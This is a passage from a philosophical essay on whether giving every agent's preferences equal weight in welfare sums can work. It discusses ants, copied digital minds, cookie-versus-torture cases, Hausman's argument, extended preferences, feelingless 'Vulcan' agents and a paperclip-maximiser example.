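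In practice, he doubts that we will have to prioritize creating insects any time soon. We know much more about giving good lives to people than to insects, and insects may suffer more than they enjoy. The long-term future of all sentient beings may also depend on whether humanity survives. But he believes we should consider insects much more than we do now when, for instance, we clear forests or expand farming.

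The conclusion is harder to avoid under equal say. In Sebo's argument, the number of ants has to make up for how little each one feels. If an ant's capacity for pleasure and pain were a ten-millionth of a person's, all the world's ants would have only a quarter of humanity's total. Range normalisation gives every ant a full scale, so the ants outweigh us whatever their capacity. Rejecting hedonism doesn't help either. Sebo suggests that a non-hedonist might deny that human and ant well-being are comparable, but putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 and adding the results already compares them.

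### Agents made to order

Counting ants as agents doesn't change which ants exist, but some choices do affect which agents will exist. In those choices, the zero point of each agent's scale matters, unlike with a fixed population, because an agent that exists under only one option adds its whole score to that option and, on the simplest assumption, nothing to the others.

Neither range normalisation nor variance normalisation was designed to decide which lives are worth creating. Range normalisation scores an agent's worst outcome as 0, so creating another agent can never lower the total, even if nearly everything goes badly for it. Under variance normalisation with the mean set to zero, a new agent raises the total only if that agent does better than its own average.

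*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries, because software is quick to copy. The makers of these minds could also choose what they want. One of the paper's examples is a preference that somebody press a particular red button at least once. If a manufacturer made ten billion minds with only this preference, a single press would add ten billion points under range normalisation, more than giving every living person their best outcome would.

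Tomasik distinguishes two views of what a preference utilitarian values, which have different implications for the red button. On one view, it is good for satisfied preferences to exist, so creating the minds and pressing the button is an achievement. So is giving everyone the extra preference that 2 + 2 should equal 4. On the other view, we should try to bring about what existing agents want, and adding new wants that are easy to satisfy doesn't count as an achievement.

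Under the second view, no one can raise the total by making contented button-lovers, but people can still create supporters. Suppose Chris can copy himself. With three Chrises and one Dorothy, the tall tower beats the low tower by 3 points to 2.7. If Dorothy then makes one copy of herself, the low tower wins again, by 3.3 to 3, and Chris has a reason to make more copies. If companies count as agents, he may not even need digital technology, because he could register a few whose only purpose is to build domino towers.

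The cheapest supporters to create would be minimal systems. Shulman and Bostrom ask how welfare increases with the size and cost of a mind. If welfare increases more slowly than cost, a given budget produces the most welfare when it is spent on vast numbers of tiny minds. Equal say is the extreme case, because an agent's weight doesn't increase with its size. They note that equal-say rules mostly prevent a single mind from dominating through very strong preferences, but that protection is worth little if the same budget can buy a million minds with weak preferences.

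They suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies, so that Chris and all his copies would have one vote between them. Alternatively, they suggest that the law could limit how fast anyone may create new minds. They argue that we would probably want similar limits on human births if people could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes.

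This is a sensible rule for elections, but it doesn't settle how much the copies matter. If a thousand copies of Chris can each be harmed, giving each one a thousandth of his weight seems far too little. Shulman and Bostrom also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. A planner who gives copies less moral weight because they are copies violates both this principle and anonymity. Counting identical preferences only once would be worse, since a million people with the same fear of starving would then count as one.

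The planner could instead freeze the list of agents on a certain date. niplav imagines a preference for as many copies of itself as possible. A planner who kept updating the list might end up filling the universe with that preference. Freezing the list would prevent this, but it would also leave out everyone born after that date.

### Raising the bar, or accepting the result

A minimum complexity requirement would exclude many of these agents. If the planner counted only systems with at least 1,000 neurons, nematodes (microscopic worms with about 300 neurons) would get no weight, but ants would keep theirs. Wherever the planner sets the minimum, one more neuron can take a system from no weight to the same weight as a person. This jump is especially large under equal say, which has no intermediate weights. Tomasik avoids it by giving simple systems tiny weights (he would rather thwart ten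 million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds), but that is no longer equal say.

The result would also depend almost entirely on where the line is drawn. Ants would together have 2.5 million times humanity's weight if they were above it, and none if they were below it. A planner who is unsure might weight the ants by the probability that they qualify, but even at one in 100,000 they would have 25 times the weight of humanity. Manufacturers would also know exactly how simple a mind could be and still qualify.

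Counting only conscious agents has a better rationale, because it is easier to see why we should care about a system that has experiences. It would probably exclude thermostats and companies, but it would exclude the digital minds only if they aren't conscious. Shulman and Bostrom point out that under many theories of consciousness, extremely small networks seem to count as conscious. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) argues that even people who think consciousness is all or nothing should assign some probability to existing programs that learn from reward signals having morally relevant experiences.

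Uncertainty about consciousness leads to what Sebo calls "Pascal's bugging", in which an enormous population takes priority even though each member has only a tiny chance of being sentient. One response is to ignore very small probabilities. That might justify excluding microbes, but it is much less convincing for ants, whose chance of being conscious doesn't seem negligible.

The remaining reply is to accept that ants outweigh people. Sebo's reasons for accepting his conclusion deserve serious consideration, and he is right that a much smaller being might find our preference for human-sized populations just as strange. But he accepts it because he supposes that the insects would have more total pleasure than we would. Someone who accepts the ants' majority under range normalisation can't give that reason, because the majority would be the same if each ant felt a thousand times less.

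## Can equal weighting tell a mild preference from an agonising one?

Range normalisation ignores how much an ant feels, and Tomasik's cookie example raises the same problem with just two agents. One agent's whole scale runs from 62 cookies to 63, and the other's runs from days of torture to a fulfilling life. Under range normalisation, a planner who must choose between providing the extra cookie and preventing the torture faces a tie. If there are two cookie-eaters, the planner should hand out the cookies and let the torture go ahead.

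Switching to another normalisation rule doesn't help, because all the rules described earlier also produce a tie when each agent has only two possible outcomes, both equally likely.

A longer list of outcomes might help, as it did for the kindergarten children. Suppose the cookie-eater could also suffer torture, and would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of it to get the 63rd cookie. The cookie would then span only a millionth of the cookie-eater's scale, and preventing the torture would easily outweigh it. This may be why the range rule seems tolerable among people, nearly all of whom can suffer terribly. But some agents may be unable to suffer anything worse than a missing cookie, and a longer list wouldn't reduce their weight.

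### Strength within one life and between two

An agent's utility function records how strong each preference is compared with the agent's other preferences, but range normalisation can only stipulate how strong it is compared with another agent's.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe how theorists came to infer how strongly a person wants something from her preferences. The simplest desire theory counts how many of a person's desires come true, so a new bicycle improves her life as much as a good job, even if she wants the job far more. Theorists usually fix this by looking at her preferences instead. She prefers having the job without the bicycle to having the bicycle without the job, so the job improves her life more. This works within one life, but we can't tell from her ranking whether she wants the job more than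 her neighbour wants his.

The two kinds of strength are easy to confuse. Suppose Maya and Leo both have headaches, and for each of them the worst possible outcome is torture and the best is a day without pain. Maya would accept up to a one-in-1,000 risk of torture to get rid of her headache, but Leo would accept at most one in a million. The headache takes up a thousandth of Maya's scale and a millionth of Leo's, so under equal weighting a planner with one aspirin should give it to Maya. That seems right if Leo minds headaches less than she does. But he would make the same choices if he minded them just as much and dreaded torture a thousand times more, and then he would miss out on the aspirin only because of his greater dread.

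Tomasik considers a more extreme person, who would not accept even one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. If she also refuses every risk of torture, however small, she violates the continuity axiom and has no utility function. Tomasik would probably treat her preference as extremely strong but finite. Range normalisation would then stop her from overruling everyone else, but torture would take up almost all of her scale, leaving her hardly any say about anything else.

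### Hausman's argument against preference satisfaction

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), Hausman uses the range rule, which he calls the zero-one rule, to argue against the preference theory of welfare. The argument has three premises:

1. The zero-one rule is the only way to compare how well satisfied different people's preferences are.
2. The comparisons it yields are ethically unacceptable.
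3. If a theory of welfare can't provide ethically acceptable comparisons between people, we should reject it.

It follows that welfare is not preference satisfaction.

Defenders of the zero-one rule usually appeal to fairness, but Hausman argues for the first premise from what it would mean for welfare to be preference satisfaction. Suppose Ira and Jill are both at the very bottom of their rankings. Neither has any preference satisfied to any degree, so if welfare is preference satisfaction, Jill can't be worse off than Ira. Anyone who thinks she is must be counting something other than preference satisfaction, such as how she feels.

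Hausman also argues from a change in preferences. Suppose Jill is worse off at the bottom of her ranking than Ira is at the bottom of his. Her preferences then change to match Ira's, and she is still at the bottom. Her preferences are no better satisfied than before, so her welfare hasn't changed. But she now has the same preferences and position as Ira, so she must be as well off as he is, which means her welfare has risen. Hausman concludes from this contradiction that the two were equally well off all along, and he argues the same way about people at the top.

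Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, whether or not it could happen. (If we knew only how a person ranked these things, and not the relative gaps between them, he thinks we could compare only the top, the bottom and an undifferentiated middle.) The scale's breadth makes a person's welfare depend on their imagination. Suppose two prisoners share a cell. One can imagine nothing better than a larger cell, while the other dreams of a palace. If their preferences are otherwise alike, the dreamer is lower on her scale and so counts as worse off, even if she is just as cheerful. Hausman accepts this consequence but blames the preference theory for it. Counting only rational and well-informed preferences might exclude the most extravagant and the most modest wants, but he thinks the rule would still be implausible.

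The first premise is the most doubtful. A preference theorist could say that Ira and Jill are equally badly off at the bottom, but that Jill gains more by reaching the top because she cares more, just as a large glass and a small one contain the same amount of water when empty but not when full. The argument about changing preferences doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that Jill's welfare stays the same as long as she stays at the top, which this theorist would deny. Hausman can reply that nothing in a preference ranking corresponds to the size of the glass. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks preferences are nothing more than preference structure, including most people who would want to use the range rule.

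Ruth Weintraub disputes the first and third premises in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996). She argues that Hausman fails to establish the first, and that the third, if correct, would also undermine other plausible theories of what is good for people. Hedonism may be one of them. A hedonist can at least look for similarities between two people's brain states, as Greaves and Lederman point out, but it isn't obvious that these would yield a common unit of pleasure.

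### Do gambles measure well-being?

Hausman's argument assumes that utilities correctly represent the gaps within one person's preferences. Sen and Weymark doubted that these gaps measure well-being. They were objecting to Harsanyi, who had treated a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as a sum of welfare.

In the domino case, Chris's low tower has a utility of 0.7 because he is indifferent between that tower and a 70 per cent chance of a tall one. But he might dislike taking chances, and a low tower might do only half as much for him as a tall one. Suppose we square everyone's utilities, so that the low tower is worth 0.49 to Chris and 0.36 to Dorothy. The new numbers still rank the three outcomes correctly for each of them, though their expected values no longer predict which gambles each would take. The low tower's total falls from 1.3 to 0.85, while the other two options still score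 1, so this compromise falls from first place to last.

Harsanyi's theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Sen agreed that these numbers are important for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw no obligation to use them whenever we talk about welfare. He said his own welfare numbers came from introspection. Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us choose policies by adding up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities while refusing to call them welfare, and he dismissed this as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

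Greaves thinks the two sides may have been talking past each other because they disagreed about what gives a concept meaning. Harsanyi was perhaps an operationalist, who thinks a quantity needs a measurement procedure, and gambles provide one. Sen treated well-being as a primitive idea grasped by intuition. Greaves rejects both positions. She suggests that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't pick out one exact scale. People could say that one outcome was better for Chris than another, but this didn't settle whether the low tower was worth 0.7 or 0.49. On this view, the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup", and Harsanyi was entitled to choose a scale.

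She is tentative about this claim, and it seems easier to accept for domino towers than for pain. Someone who says that one burn hurt far more than another doesn't seem to be talking about gambles, even loosely. But even if her claim is right, her defence covers only the gaps within one person's life, because she sets aside comparisons between people. The dispute also doesn't affect the cookie example, because each agent there has only two outcomes, scored 0 and 1, and those scores stay the same when squared.

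### Would you rather be the cookie-eater?

Harsanyi and Arrow suggested another way to compare different people's welfare. Besides asking Makena whether she prefers meat to fish, we can ask whether she would rather be herself, with her own tastes, eating meat, or Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. Philosophers call preferences of this second kind extended preferences.

Extended preferences seem to solve the cookie problem. In one coin toss, heads makes you the cookie-eater with 63 cookies and tails makes you the torture victim. In another, heads makes you the cookie-eater with 62 cookies and tails gives you the other agent's fulfilling life. Nearly everyone would choose the second toss. If their extended preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, the step from torture to a fulfilling life is bigger for them than the step from 62 cookies to 63.

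Greaves and Lederman argue that Makena can coherently prefer to be Laurence, even though she could never be him. They use an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a madman called Heimson believes that he himself is David Hume, though he may know that Heimson isn't Hume. We therefore need a way to describe beliefs about who one is, and the same method will work for preferences. One way is to have people rank pairs, each consisting of a possible world and a person in it whose place they would occupy. Makena can have this preference while knowing who she is, since people can prefer things they know to be false, as a sick person prefers to be well.

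The harder problem is that people disagree. Harsanyi thought that everyone would have the same extended preferences if we described each life fully enough, including whatever caused the person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman reject this, using a case from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. Even if Olga learns how a banker comes to love money, she may still prefer an academic's life with an academic's tastes, because whatever shaped her values also shapes this preference.

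She may even think so little of a banker's values that, if she had them, she would want them frustrated. Suppose she would rather be Neil working as an academic than Neil working as a banker, although Neil himself prefers banking. Neil takes a similar view of Olga's life. Both might still agree that it is better to be Olga the banker than Neil the banker, and better to be Neil the academic than Olga the academic. If everyone else agrees with them about those two comparisons, a preference theorist has to accept four claims:

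- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga the banker is better off than Neil the banker, because everyone would rather be her.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Neil the academic is better off than Olga the academic, because everyone would rather be him.

These claims form a circle, so they can't all be true. The theorist could avoid the circle by overruling Olga's and Neil's preferences about their own lives, but that would abandon the preference theory.

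Alternatively, the theorist could count only the preferences of people who know which lives are better and whose preferences never conflict with that knowledge. Everyone would then have to defer to Neil about his own life. But if Olga and Neil can still disagree about whose life is better, neither life can be better than the other, because otherwise one of them would prefer the worse life. With millions of people, nearly every pair of lives would become incomparable. One informed, rational ascetic who would rather be the torture victim than the cookie-eater would be enough to make those two lives incomparable.

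The theorist could insist that ideal preferences never disagree, but Greaves and Lederman find this odd. Robert's ideal preferences could then depend on whether Sarah exists, simply because they have to match hers. The explanation of welfare also becomes circular. One life would be better than another because rational people prefer it, and their preferences would count as rational partly because they favour the better life.

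They conclude that preference theorists should look elsewhere, and sketch two alternatives. The structuralist approach bases comparisons on the shape of each person's ranking, for example by counting positions. It gives the same result for the cookies as before, since each agent's outcomes are one position apart. The primitivist approach holds that some people simply want things more strongly than others do, as when we say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. This would give the torture victim the stronger claim, and it would provide the size of the glass that Hausman's argument leaves out. However, the approach is largely unexplored, and a planner using it needs information about strength that preference structure doesn't contain.

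### Rough comparisons

A planner may not need exact information about well-being. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) points out that some comparisons are easy. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp, few people would deny that Zara is better off. He thinks comparisons this crude are enough for many policies, such as disaster relief or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

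A rough comparison can be enough to settle a choice. In the domino example, the low tower is best if a point for Dorothy is worth between 0.5 and 1.75 points for Chris, so a planner who is sure only that the figure is between 0.8 and 1.5 can choose that tower. If the planner knows only that the figure is between 1 and 2, the low tower is still better than the tall one, but the choice between the low tower and no tower remains open. In the cookie case, a much wider range settles the choice, because the planner should prevent the torture whether it is a thousand or a billion times as bad as missing a cookie.

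Pivato represents a person's situation as a psychology paired with a set of physical circumstances. His ordering ranks some of these pairs and leaves others unranked, but it always agrees with each person's preferences about their own circumstances. The gaps could mean that we don't know who is better off, or that there is no fact to know.

He argues that we already make comparisons of this kind within our own lives. Someone who remembers being happier at university than at school is comparing two people with somewhat different personalities. So is someone deciding whether to have psychotherapy, since it may change what they want. If people can compare their past and future selves, he finds it plausible that they can make at least some comparisons with other people.

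The argument gets weaker as minds become less alike, because nobody remembers being a very different creature, such as an ant. One of Pivato's axioms also fits people better than simple agents. It requires that, whatever state one agent is in, the other has some possible state that is at least as bad. The cookie-eater violates this axiom because it has no state as bad as torture. A planner could drop the axiom and still judge that torture is worse than 62 cookies, but that judgement would come from what the planner knows about torture, not from the two agents' preferences.

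### A common unit from outside

In a 1957 book, the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa observed that we seem to have no "outside thing" that two people could both use to measure their utilities. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) propose one. In their simplest example, everyone's utility is the amount they have of one good plus some function of the amount they have of another. Giving anyone *t* more units of the first good raises their utility by *t*, so a unit of that good can serve as a common unit of utility.

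They extend this to cases where no physical good can serve as the common unit. The unit can be any systematic change to the situation, provided that its amounts can be added together and that adding *t* units raises each person's utility by exactly *t*, wherever they start. Utilities are comparable if they share such a unit. A planner who relies only on such comparisons, and otherwise satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions, has to add up the utilities.

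The unit could be a shift in probabilities. Chris and Dorothy both prefer a guaranteed low tower to an even chance of a tall tower or none. Exchanging the gamble for the low tower gives Chris a gain of 0.2 and Dorothy a gain of 0.1, each measured on their own scale. If we make this exchange the common unit, we treat their gains as equal, so a point on Dorothy's scale must count for twice as much as a point on Chris's. Basing the unit on a different gamble gives different weights.

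| Gamble exchanged for a low tower | Chris's gain | Dorothy's gain | Weight of Dorothy's points relative to Chris's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% tall, 50% none | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | No tower |
| 55% tall, 45% none | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | Low tower |
| 65% tall, 35% none | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Tall tower |

All three units satisfy the definition, and each makes a different option win. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that many units may be valid and that choosing among them takes further economic or normative considerations. When everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes, as they would with sums of money, one possible unit is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, which gives relative utilitarianism. Other shifts give Harsanyi's sum with different weights, and with another kind of unit the planner must multiply utilities instead of adding them.

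In the cookie case, the unit could combine a chance of the extra cookie with an equally large cut in the risk of torture, and the tie would return. If the cut were only a millionth as large, preventing the torture would count for a million cookies. Most people would think the smaller cut is closer to the truth, but they would be relying on what they already believe about torture.

Some groups have no common unit, because no change is better for everyone. For example, if a light switch prefers to be on and a man wants its lamp to stay dark, anything that makes light more likely satisfies one preference and frustrates the other. Money can also fail as a common unit. In one of the paper's examples, two taxes raise the same revenue from three households. Adding up the households' utilities expressed in money favours one tax, but those utilities share no common unit. Rescaling them to a common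 unit favours the other tax.

Caradonna and Raines say that comparable utilities needn't reflect what anyone experiences. Their test shows whether a planner can consistently treat a set of utilities as having a common unit, and a planner who gives the cookie and the torture equal weight can pass it.

### A fair procedure?

A defender of equal say could deny that the range rule was ever supposed to measure how much things matter, rather than try to show that the torture matters more than the cookie. Elections don't measure this either. A voter whose house is in the path of a new road has far more at stake than one who will never drive on it, but each gets one vote, and most people think that is fair.

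Pivato describes a tradition in economics that rejects comparisons between people and selects outcomes using only their separate preferences and some procedural conditions. He includes Segal's derivation of relative utilitarianism in this tradition. He also notes that some bargaining rules that require comparisons satisfy conditions of their own that may be quite desirable, so avoiding comparisons doesn't guarantee a good result.

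On this reading, much of Hausman's argument doesn't apply. The dreaming prisoner may be just as well off as her cellmate, whatever their positions on the scale, because those positions were never meant to show how well off they are. But according to Weintraub, Hausman also complains that the zero-one rule is unfair. If the rule is unfair, calling it a procedure doesn't justify it. Its defender has to say that fairness requires equal influence, even when one person has far more to lose.

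That is a reasonable position when people disagree about who has more to lose. Olga and Neil might never agree whose career matters more, and neither would trust the other to set the weights. It is much less reasonable when the answer is obvious. An election official cannot check what each voter has at stake, but the planner in the cookie example knows that one agent faces torture, and it is hard to see why fairness should require the planner to ignore this.

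A defender who gives this reply also gives up the claim that people fare best under the option with the highest total. A theory of social welfare is supposed to identify the option under which people fare best. If two cookie-eaters outvote a torture victim, the defender can say that everyone had an equal say, but not that the outcome was better for the group. Tomasik would weight preferences by intensity when asking what is good in itself, but use each agent's own utility function for strategic calculations, where normalising only makes the arithmetic easier.

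Most defenders of equal weighting would presumably want to exclude torture from the options put to a vote, as constitutions do with violations of some basic rights. But someone has to decide which outcomes to exclude. If defenders exclude torture but not the loss of a cookie because torture is much worse for whoever suffers it, they have made the interpersonal comparison that the procedure was meant to avoid. A right against torture might have some other basis, but it couldn't come from the agents' normalised preferences, which are the same in both cases.

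## Does a preference matter if nothing is felt?

The torture victim in the cookie example presumably feels a great deal, and the cookie-eater at least a little. Suppose the cookie-eater feels nothing. It reliably chooses 63 cookies over 62, but it wouldn't enjoy the extra cookie or miss it. Many people would say that its preference then has no moral importance, and that a planner would be wrong to give it even a millionth of the weight of a person's preference. On this view, preferences matter only because of the feelings that normally go with them.

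This objection goes further than the complaint that equal weights ignore intensity. If it is right, agents without feelings are left out of the sum, so there is no need to decide how much weight to give them.

### What a preference structure records

Things can go well or badly from someone's own point of view in at least four ways. Suppose Ann swims in a cold lake every morning.

- Hedonic states are pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The water hurts at first, and Ann feels wonderful afterwards.
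- Felt desires are urges that pull at her attention, as hunger and fear do. At six in the morning she longs to stay in bed.
- Judgements of value are beliefs about what is good, bad or better. Ann believes that swimming makes her a calmer parent.
- Choices are what she does, or would do if she had the option. She gets up and swims.

In people, desire, judgement and enjoyment usually influence one another, but they can also conflict. Every morning Ann longs to stay in bed but judges that she should get up, and an addict can crave a drug without enjoying it.

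A preference structure built from gambles records choices. If an observer asks Ann which gamble she prefers instead of watching her take one, her answer may also express a judgement of value. Her feelings affect the structure only if they change what she chooses or says. If she lost every feeling but kept taking the same gambles, her utility function would not change.

We could rule out thermostats by defining choice more narrowly, so that it requires conscious control. But the planner couldn't tell from the numbers whether an agent meets that requirement, and would have to find out some other way.

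### Wanting something without being drawn to it

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, argues that choices are the wrong thing to count. He uses an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who badly wants to go for a walk but spends the afternoon with a depressed acquaintance instead. Nobody forced him, so in some sense he must have wanted to visit, yet he could truthfully say that he didn't want to go at all. Heathwood concludes that "want" is ambiguous. A behavioural desire is a disposition to try to get something, and its strength depends on what the person would choose. Genuine attraction means that the thing appeals to the person, and its strength is how much it appeals. Heathwood thinks that satisfying a desire benefits us only if it involves genuine attraction.

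One of his cases shows what goes wrong if we use choices to measure welfare. You and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you're full and let your friend have it. The craving lasts all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently. Your preference structure puts your friend having the slice at 1 and you having it at 0, and so does your friend's. After range normalisation, giving it to your friend scores 2 in total and giving it to you scores 0, as though you had given nothing up. If we counted only cravings, each option would score 1. Tomasik worries about similar double counting, since helping someone also satisfies everyone who cares about that person.

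Heathwood doesn't exclude desires just for being unselfish. If you would enjoy watching your friend eat the slice and feel guilty about eating it yourself, giving it away may be best for you, because his theory counts those feelings too.

In another case, which he takes from Fred Feldman, Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when another visitor remarks how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She agrees, but feels neither fear nor relief, because she knows dinosaurs are extinct. Yet her desire not to be eaten by one is among the strongest she has all day, measured by her choices, since she would pay more to satisfy it than almost any other. On a theory that adds up satisfied preferences, overhearing the remark would therefore benefit her tremendously.

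One objection is that Heathwood's theory also excludes too much. A being that has only behavioural desires and is superb at chess may seem to do better if it wins. Heathwood suspects that people who think so are picturing Spock, the supposedly emotionless character in *Star Trek*, who in fact cares about many things and even cries. The being in the example has to be more like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It tries to win, but winning doesn't appeal to it and it doesn't mind losing. He thinks that once we imagine it correctly, we'll see that nothing benefits it. It might do well or badly in the sense that a car does badly without an oil change, but he gives that sense no moral importance.

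If Heathwood is right, the light switch gets no weight, however a planner normalises its preferences, and ants get weight only if something appeals to them or repels them. That removes much of the embarrassment of counting simple systems, but it also weakens the evidence that preference theorists rely on. Economists like the behavioural sense of desire partly because they can observe choices. Heathwood answers that making welfare easier to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare more likely to be true. But a planner who accepts his theory can no longer infer Gosling's welfare from his decision to visit his acquaintance, and has to find out how Gosling felt about it.

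### Vulcans

Heathwood's chess player wins without caring, and as he describes it, it isn't invested in its goals at all. It is harder to dismiss an agent that has no feelings but believes its goals are important. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls such agents philosophical Vulcans, after the species Spock belongs to. They consciously see, think and act, but they never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. A Vulcan might spend her life on science because she judges that it matters. Peter Carruthers had earlier imagined a partial Vulcan called Phenumb, who can feel pain but has no feelings connected with his desires, and argued that Phenumb has moral status. (A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake in moral decisions.)

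Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He also wouldn't kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. He judges killing a Vulcan to be about as bad as killing a person and far worse than killing a chicken.

Chalmers supports this intuition with an argument about people whose feelings are all very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is odd that removing the last trace of feeling should make an enormous moral difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, then people with a narrow emotional range already matter much less than people with a wide one, which he thinks is obviously false.

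The argument is persuasive about killing, but it doesn't show that every disappointment matters equally. A woman with faint feelings can have the same claim not to be killed as her neighbour, even if losing a chess game is worse for the neighbour, who will be miserable for a week. Chalmers himself says that feelings can make a great difference to how well a conscious creature's life goes. So even if a planner must count Vulcans, it doesn't follow that the gap between a Vulcan's worst and best outcomes is as large as anyone else's.

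Opponents can deny that Vulcans have desires or reasons. Declan Smithies argues that evaluative beliefs can't supply reasons by themselves, because a belief either lacks justification or only passes on justification it received from something else. Chalmers replies that the same argument would apply to beliefs about mathematics. We don't think mathematical beliefs need feelings to justify them, and he sees no reason to treat beliefs about value differently. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish a brain system for wanting from one for liking and argue that either can operate without the other.

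Luke Roelofs offers a test that includes Vulcans but not everything conscious. He counts any conscious state that presents its subject with a reason to act. Pain and hunger qualify, and so does a Vulcan's belief that science is important. Someone who can't move also passes, because the state only has to be suitable for motivating action. It is less clear whether the chess player passes. If consciously pursuing a win involves seeing it as worth having, even minimally, the chess player should count a little.

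Chalmers finds even this test too strict. He describes pure thinkers, who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no sensations, feelings or motives. He thinks that killing one would be a very serious wrong. But he admits that such thinking may require a desire to think, in which case Roelofs's test would include pure thinkers.

These cases may become real. Chalmers suggests that artificial intelligence could become conscious before it has any feelings, because engineers know more about building analogues of perception and thought than of emotion.

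### Wronging someone you cannot benefit

Heathwood writes about what benefits someone, and Chalmers about who matters morally. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, shows how both could be right. He imagines Artemis, perhaps an alien or a robot, who has no feelings but reflects on what to do, makes reliable judgements about what is worthwhile, and acts on them. He argues that nothing can make her life go better or worse for her, but that we can still wrong her.

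For the claim about welfare, he appeals to the idea that what is good for someone can't leave them cold, and everything leaves Artemis cold. He also points out that most theories of welfare give feelings an essential role. Hedonism does, as do desire theories like Heathwood's, and even theories that list several goods tend to include ones such as happiness and loving relationships.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey disagrees. He describes Stan, a successful city lawyer who judges that moving to a small town near his family would be good for him. Stan is so burnt out that he feels nothing at the prospect, yet he seems to value it. Mogensen answers that burnout is masking a feeling that Stan would otherwise have. If Stan were full of energy in the city and became glum whenever he visited the town, we would doubt that small-town life was good for him, whatever he believed.

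That seems right about Stan, but it may not apply to Artemis. The revised Stan's bad feelings about the town are evidence against his belief, while Artemis has no feelings that could count against hers. Someone who thinks a scientific discovery would be good for Artemis can accept everything Mogensen says about Stan.

Mogensen also argues separately that we can wrong Artemis. Some of our duties to people come from respect for their right to run their own lives, not from concern for their welfare. If your housemate is a vegan for moral reasons, you shouldn't slip meat into her lentil stew, even if she would never taste it and the protein would do her good. Artemis also has a life to run, so it would be strange if we could interfere with it as we pleased. Mogensen thinks it would be wrong to kill any number of agents like her to give a hamster a huckleberry. He adds that killing a depressed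 person seems about as wrong as killing a happy one, so our objection to killing people can't depend entirely on the welfare they lose.

If Mogensen is right, a planner shouldn't give Artemis any weight in a sum of welfare, but she still has a claim against being killed or manipulated. One point on a scale from 0 to 1 represents that claim poorly, because enough hamsters could outweigh it. Someone who sees equal say as a fair procedure might welcome this result and give one vote to every agent that can run its own life. That procedure would leave out mice, which can suffer but probably can't reflect on how to live.

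Mogensen leaves open whether we can wrong an agent like Artemis only if she is conscious, and he worries that requiring consciousness might be a prejudice, as ignoring other species is. Andrew Lee, in *Speciesism & Sentientism*, answers that requiring consciousness is unlike speciesism, because some non-human animals clearly have interests and no non-conscious entity clearly does. By contrast, Delon argues in *Agential value* that things can have positive or negative value for a being that isn't sentient, and that any being for which they do has moral status.

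Chalmers tests his view by considering philosophical zombies, which are as much like people as possible but not conscious. He is inclined to think that they don't matter. But if he had to choose between killing a chicken and killing a planet of zombies, he would kill the chicken, because he isn't certain enough to risk such a moral disaster.

### What would you give a paperclip maximiser?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what helping an agent without feelings would involve. His example is Clippy, an AI system that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Suppose you want to do something for Clippy's own good. Giving it pleasure wouldn't help, since Clippy would rather you spent the money on paperclips. Making paperclips would satisfy its preference, but it is hard to say that they would be good for Clippy. It doesn't want them for itself, and it would prefer to be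 melted down if that would yield more paperclips than it could ever make.

We can usually distinguish what people want for themselves from what they want for others or for the world. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who wants his sister not to suffer. If she suffers without his knowledge, we would normally say that this is bad for her but not for him. Clippy's preferences don't divide this way. A planner could still put them on a scale from 0 to 1, but a high score would mean only that there were a lot of paperclips.

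Carlsmith would happily make a few paperclips for a conscious Clippy that lies awake at night hoping for more, even if Clippy never found out. He loses interest if Clippy is an unconscious factory with sophisticated software. This difference troubles him, because if preferences deserve weight, it is presumably because they are preferences, not because the beings who have them are emotional enough to arouse his sympathy. Still, he can't bring himself to care about the factory.

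Carlsmith would also give up only so much for a conscious Clippy. If distant star systems held so many paperclip maximisers that building paperclip factories would satisfy more preferences overall than saving human lives, he would still save the lives. Feelings may explain why Carlsmith is willing to make any paperclips at all, but they can't fully explain why he would save the lives, since the distant Clippys could have feelings too. He also thinks some of the things people want are more worth promoting than paperclips, and admits that this is his own judgement, which Clippy wouldn't share.

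### Treating others as they would want

Tomasik finds the preference view plausible mainly because he wants other people to satisfy his preferences, which isn't always the same as making him happier. Under the Golden Rule, we should treat others as we would want them to treat us, so he concludes that we should satisfy their preferences too. He applies this to conscious aliens whose overriding goal is to compute digits of pi. If we were those aliens, we would care a great deal about that goal, even though it seems absurd to us now.

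In Carlsmith's example, you can either send him on a luxury cruise or raise by five per cent the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia, though he would never live to see it. He asks for the utopia. If you send him on the cruise for his own sake, he'll be extremely annoyed, which is an odd effect for an act meant to help him.

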